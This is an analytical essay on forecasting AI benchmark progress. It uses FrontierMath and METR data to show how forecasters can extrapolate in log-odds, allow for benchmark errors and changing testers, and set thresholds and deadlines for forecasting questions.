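*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the first model released after the analysis did not fit its S-curve. The post accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but argues that it need not end around the time someone analyses it. UN forecasters, for example, have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off.

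The post recommends Lindy's law to people who have no theory of what drives a trend. Under this law, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one simple version, a trend that is T years old has a chance of s / (T + s) of ending within s years. The AI trend is seven years old if counted from 2019, so its chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The weakness of this formula is that its result depends on the chosen starting date. Counting from the first reasoning models in September 2024 makes the trend only about two years old, and the formula then gives about 50%. This is close to Ge and colleagues' argument that each new method has its own plateau.

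#### Curves that agree about the past

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four types of curve to METR's task results and found that they matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts for a one-month time horizon. The exponential curve reached it in September 2028 and the fastest-growing curve in November 2027, while the curve that levels off almost never did. METR staff replied in the comments that data going back to 2019 would favour exponential or slightly faster growth, but when the author added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well.

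The shape of the growth curve also depends on what is measured. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models' reliability with that of people on the same tasks, instead of using a fixed 50% success rate, and finds that time horizons are growing faster than exponentially.

*METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR still found the same pace in November 2026, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

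### What can be known at release?

A benchmark's starting score, spread of difficulty, size and error rate all help in principle, though some matter less than one might expect.

Among the well-known benchmarks since 2020 that have reached 90%, those with low starting scores did not last longer. FrontierMath started at 2% and took at most 22 months, while MMLU started at 48.9% and took 39 months. If scores on every benchmark rose at the same rate of 1.7 a year in log-odds, one that started at 2% would take 43 months to reach 90%, and one that started at 30% would take 21 months. But the rate differed more than fourfold between benchmarks, which hid the effect of the starting score.

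A benchmark lasts longer if its tasks vary widely in difficulty, and METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer. Scores take about 7.3 doublings of the time horizon to rise from 10% to 90% if all the tasks are equally long, but about 10.6 if task lengths are spread evenly from two minutes to 34 hours on a logarithmic scale. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 26 months for the first benchmark and 38 for the second. Designers can estimate the spread before release by timing people on the tasks.

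Adding tasks to a test doesn't change the expected date of a 90% score, but it makes early scores more informative. The standard error of a 10% score equals about three months of typical progress on a test with 50 tasks, and less than one month on a test with 1,000.

The error rate matters most near the top of the scale. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, a system must solve 94.7% of the others to score 90%, which delays that score by about five months at the typical pace of progress. If 9% are impossible, the delay is 16 months, and if more than 10% are, no system can reach 90% by answering correctly. The error rate is seldom known at release. Researchers published the audit of MMLU years after the benchmark's release, and the audit of FrontierMath 18 months after its release.

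Fame and secrecy seem to be of little use for prediction, judging by the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied.

### Poor fits and new methods

A forecast can fail because its curve described the data available at the time poorly. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, for example, combined results from very different agent programs. One of them was too high, which faster progress can't explain. More data, a larger benchmark or consistent testing conditions can reduce such errors, and testing the forecasting method on past scores can often reveal them.

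A forecast can also fail because developers find a new way to train models. Past scores don't reflect methods that nobody has used yet, so a curve can fit them perfectly and still be wrong a year later. Ho and colleagues' September 2024 test shows the typical pattern, in which the line fits well up to a certain date and later results fall mostly on one side of it. Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models might outperform their forecasts, because they had fitted their curves almost entirely to earlier models.

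Confidence intervals from a fitted curve usually cover only the uncertainty in the fit. Suppose a curve predicts saturation in 24 months. If a new method doubles the pace after six months, saturation comes in month 15. If existing methods start to yield smaller gains and the pace halves at that point instead, it comes in month 42. The fit doesn't give the probability of either event, so forecasters have to estimate it from how often the pace has changed before and from what they know about current research.

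## How can a threshold and a deadline be set from recent progress?

A question writer can extend a benchmark's recent pace of progress in log-odds, allow for that pace to halve or double, and pick a threshold that models have about an even chance of reaching by the deadline. On FrontierMath, a simple version of this calculation predicts the date when models reached 94% to within three months. The prediction depends heavily on the starting score. If the calculation starts one month later, from an unusually high score, the predicted date is three years too late.

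### A procedure for question writers

1. Look up the best score on the day the question opens. Note who measured it, on which version of the benchmark and under what limits.
2. Estimate the ceiling. Audits of the questions give an upper limit, and the share of tasks that at least one model has solved gives a rough lower limit.
3. Divide each score by the ceiling and convert the result to log-odds. A score of 0% has no log-odds, so in that case add half a task to both the solved and the unsolved count.
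4. Fit a line to the record scores of the last 12 to 18 months. Its slope is the pace. Then leave out one score at a time to see how much the slope changes.
5. Put a range around the pace. From half to double is a reasonable 80% range.
6. Work out the pace that each possible threshold and deadline would require, and choose a pair with about the right chance of a yes.
7. State what happens if the benchmark's owner corrects it, or if two testers report different scores.

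The formula for step 6 is

pace needed = [L(threshold / ceiling) − L(best score / ceiling)] / years to the deadline

where L(p) is the log-odds of p.

The window in step 4 is a compromise because a shorter one may contain only two or three records, while in early 2026 a much longer one would have included the slower progress from before reasoning models. The range in step 5 is based on recent rates of progress. The growth rate of Epoch AI's capabilities index roughly doubled in 2024, and best scores on well-known benchmarks have risen by 0.8 to 3.6 a year in log-odds, with 1.7 typical for recent benchmarks.

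### Are the FrontierMath scores comparable?

The best score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 was 2% in November 2024, 40.7% in December 2025 and 94% in September 2026, but these scores don't all come from the same version of the test. The first two are from the original. The 94% is almost certainly from the corrected version that Epoch AI released in June 2026, because errors in the original probably made such a high score impossible. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in much the same order on the corrected version but all scored higher.

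Scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. In log-odds, that gap equals about nine months of typical progress.

Epoch AI has also raised the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model can read and write per problem. In 2025 the limit was usually 100,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the current limit as one million. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 scored 25% with the lower limit and 29% with one million tokens, although a four-point gap on 290 problems could be chance. Part of the rise in scores since 2025 may therefore come from the higher limit.

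A question's official source can lag behind such changes. Our World in Data updated the data in its chart *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) on 19 August 2026, but the chart still described the original set of 350 problems. Epoch AI had replaced that set with one of 338 two months earlier. A question that named this chart as its source could have resolved on the old version of the benchmark.

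### Extending the line from 2%

In log-odds, 2% is −3.89, 40.7% is −0.38 and 94% is 2.75. The best score gained 3.52 in the 13 months to December 2025, or 3.2 a year. At that pace, the remaining 3.13 to 94% takes about 12 months, so the line gets there around December 2026.

A straight line in percentages rises by 3.0 points a month and reaches 94% around the middle of 2027. Models reached 94% in September 2026, about three months before the first date and nine months before the second.

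Much of the remaining error may come from the ceiling. If Epoch AI's review was right to flag a third of the problems, the ceiling on the original version was only about 67%. In that case, a score of 40.7% was 61% of the ceiling, already past the halfway point. The table shows each method's predicted timing for three later results, in months after December 2025.

| Result | Straight line in percentages | Log-odds, ceiling 100% | Log-odds, ceiling 67% | Actual |
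|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on the original version | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 87% on the corrected version | 16 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 94% on the corrected version | 18 | 12 | 8 | 9 |

With the lower ceiling, the line is about a month early each time. This adjustment also removes the sharp acceleration that appears in the raw scores in mid-2026. Without it, the best score gained 2.9 a year in log-odds up to March 2026 and 5.5 a year from then until September; with it, the gains were 3.4 and 3.3 a year. Most of the apparent acceleration on this benchmark may come from the switch to a corrected test.

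Nobody writing a question in December 2025 knew about the lower ceiling. Epoch AI had estimated at release that 7% of the problems contained errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but assumed 10% to be cautious. There was stronger evidence that the ceiling was at least 57%, because models had together solved that share of the problems. A writer who considered every ceiling from 57% to 98% would have got dates between June and December 2026.

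### Starting from o3's 24%

If the line starts instead from the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, the rise to 40.7% is a gain of only 0.78 in log-odds in a year. At that pace, the remaining 3.13 takes four years, and the line reaches 94% around the end of 2029. The straight line in percentages does slightly better here, reaching 94% in early 2029.

The 24% was a poor starting point because it came from OpenAI's own setup, and o3 scored much lower in Epoch AI's test. The calculation compares an unusually high early score with an ordinary later one, which understates progress over the year between them. An unusually low early score would overstate it.

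Using a single tester avoids this problem but doesn't make the pace certain. Epoch AI reports best scores of 2% in November 2024, 19% in April 2025, 29% in October and 40.7% in December. A line fitted to all four has a slope of 3.0 a year and, extended from the last score, reaches 94% in January 2027. Without the 2%, which represents about six solved problems, the slope falls to 1.5 and the date moves to January 2028.

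Such a large change is a reason to widen the range, but not to discard the first score. Dropping the 2% would have made this forecast worse, though nobody could have known that in advance. Averaging the faster and slower estimates is also risky, as Todd's low forecasts showed.

### From a pace to a threshold

Suppose a writer opens a question on 1 January 2026 with a deadline of 31 December. The fitted pace of 3.0 a year is the central estimate, and the 80% range runs from 1.5 to 6.0. The lower end happens to match the slope fitted without the 2% score. The writer uses Epoch AI's cautious error rate of 10%, so the ceiling is 90%. If the pace follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the thresholds are as follows.

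| Chance of a yes | Pace needed | Threshold with errors left in | Threshold with errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 71% | 79% |
| 75% | 2.1 | 78% | 87% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 85% | 94% |
| 25% | 4.3 | 89% | 98% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 90% | 99.7% |

The last column would have worked well, because it gives an even chance of reaching 94% by the end of the year and models reached that score in September. Every threshold in the previous column was probably impossible to reach on the original benchmark, whose real ceiling was near 67%. For this question, the rule about corrected versions mattered more than the estimated pace of progress.

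The thresholds also bunch together near the ceiling. With the errors left in, a threshold with a 25% chance of being reached is only one point below one with a 10% chance, so a small mistake about the ceiling can turn a reasonable threshold into an unreachable one. A lower threshold with an earlier deadline is safer. A threshold of 71% has a 90% chance of being reached by the end of December but a 50% chance by the end of June, because halving the time doubles the pace needed.

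### What chance should the threshold have?

A question with a 20% to 80% chance of resolving yes gives at least 0.72 bits of expected information, compared with 1 bit at 50%, so its writer doesn't have to hit 50% exactly.

Bosse and colleagues chose a much looser limit for their AI system that writes forecasting questions, described in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). One of the system's agents makes a quick forecast of each draft question to check whether the answer is too obvious. They planned to drop questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. A question at 2% provides only 0.14 bits, so this limit would remove only the very worst questions. The test forecast is still useful, and a human writer can get one by asking a colleague for a probability before publishing.

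Bosse and colleagues note that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes. That average covers every subject, so it is a poor guide to the chance that a rising benchmark score will pass a given threshold.

Other guidance is consistent with this but doesn't give a number. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Chris Adams prefers midrange forecasts of quantities to yes-or-no questions about rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute lists high-quality questions about complex, long-run topics as one of its main research areas. Its expert panel asks for percentiles of a future score, which partly avoids the need to choose a threshold, but someone still has to choose the dates.

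Metaculus' guidelines call resolution criteria the backbone of any question, and its *Question Approval Checklist* asks for absolute dates, such as "September 26, 2021" instead of "after the opening of this question". Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a bet that lacked such precision. In 2016 two people bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell meat grown from animal cells by a certain date. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide. A question about "the best score on FrontierMath" is just as vague unless the writer specifies the tier, the version and the tester.

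### Should writers correct for past underprediction?

Most forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were too low, so a question writer might raise every threshold by the size of a typical past miss. In the first year of Hypermind's contest, the results exceeded the median forecasts by 0.6 in log-odds on MMLU and by 1.9 on MATH. To test this adjustment, the table adds each of these amounts to the median forecasts from the AI Digest survey for 2025.

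| Benchmark | Median forecast | Raised by 0.6 | Raised by 1.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 55% | 82% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 73% | 91% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 75% | 92% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 98% | 80.9% |
| Average error (points) | 10.1 | 8.5 | 21.5 | – |

The smaller correction slightly reduces the average error but makes two of the four forecasts worse. The larger one more than doubles the average error. Four results from one year are too few to settle whether a fixed correction works, but they give no reason to expect that it would.

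Correcting a forecast upward is riskiest near a benchmark's ceiling. The survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was already seven points too high, and even the smaller correction would have raised it to 93%. The ceiling could be as low as 83.6% for a model that hasn't memorised any of the fixes, so a threshold of 93% could have been nearly impossible to reach.

The procedure already addresses some likely causes of low forecasts by using log-odds, a recent pace and an up-to-date starting score, so a further correction would count the same problem twice. It makes more sense to question any assumption that progress will slow, like the one behind the expert panel's forecasts of FrontierMath for 2027 and 2030. For a deadline several years away, the recent pace is a better central estimate unless there is a specific reason to expect a slowdown.

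### Alternatives to a single threshold

Even a carefully chosen threshold can turn out too easy. Several other question designs lose less information when that happens, but each has a drawback.

| Design | Advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several thresholds, one deadline | Records how far scores rose | Spreads forecasters thinly |
| The date of a given score | Records how early it came | May never resolve |
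| Open-ended answer ranges | Leave room for surprises | Hide how large a surprise was |
| Short, repeated questions | Start from fresh scores | Depend on release dates |
| Replacement after an early pass | Keeps something left to forecast | The new benchmark may start near 0% |
| A pooled capability index | Outlasts any one benchmark | Has no natural unit |

A ladder needs only a few thresholds. Three thresholds with a 75%, 50% and 25% chance of being reached divide the outcomes into four equally likely groups and provide 2 bits of expected information, twice as much as one threshold can. For the corrected FrontierMath at the end of 2026, those thresholds would be scores of 87%, 94% and 98%. Further thresholds add less and less information. The answers are also closely related, so a forecaster who gets all three right deserves little more credit than for getting one right.

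Asking for the date works well when the writer is confident in the estimate of the ceiling but not of the pace. With the pace range used above, the 80% range for reaching 94% on the corrected FrontierMath runs from June 2026 to December 2027, with a median of December 2026. The actual date, September 2026, falls well within that range. A yes-or-no question with a deadline in mid-2026 or late 2027 would have missed most of this uncertainty. The answers should include "later" and "never" in case the threshold is above the ceiling.

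Answer ranges of equal width in percentage points can take very different amounts of time to cross. At the typical pace, a score takes about three months to rise from 50% to 60%, but 17 months to rise from 90% to 99%. Boundaries at 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are evenly spaced in log-odds, so a score rising at that pace takes about seven months to get from each one to the next.

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, with a deadline at the end of 2026, uses ten-point ranges and a top range of 90% or more. In one snapshot, traders gave an 84% chance that the best score would be below 80%. Claude Fable 5 then scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June. If that result counts, it ruled out all but the top two ranges more than six months before the deadline. The market's rules accept an updated version "with comparable difficulty", but traders could dispute whether the corrected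 version qualifies, since the corrections raised every model's score. A clearer rule would accept corrections but exclude new, harder problems.

Questions with short deadlines limit the error from an out-of-date starting score, because the writer checks the score again every few months. Resolving four quarterly questions would take less than an hour a year, since Bosse and colleagues found that an expert with AI help took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully. But the answer to a three-month question may depend on whether a company releases its next model in the last week of one quarter or the first week of the next. Short deadlines also don't test long-range forecasts, which have had the largest errors. A writer can test both short-range and long-range forecasts by keeping one distant deadline and collecting new forecasts for it every quarter.

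A replacement rule should fix the next threshold in advance, for example one unit higher in log-odds. A question about 50% would lead to one about 73%, then one about 88%. The original "yes" has to stay on the record so that later reviews of forecasters' accuracy include the early passes.

Once a benchmark saturates, the question writer needs a new one, and the procedure may not work on it at first. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a much harder successor, with 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The 95% confidence interval for two out of 68 runs from about 0.4% to 10%, which spans two years of typical progress. There is no earlier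 rate of progress to extrapolate from, and nobody knows how many of the problems are within reach of AI systems. Until more scores come in, asking when the fifth or tenth problem will be solved would probably be more useful than choosing a threshold for a fixed deadline.

Harder tests can replace old ones in a pooled measure such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* without ending the series, but a threshold on this index is harder to interpret than a percentage. Refits can also shift past scores, so a question should specify the version of the index or state the threshold as a gain over a named model in the same data release.

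A single index also hides differences between fields, so a question about one field should use the index for that field. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. At the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals nearly five months of progress.
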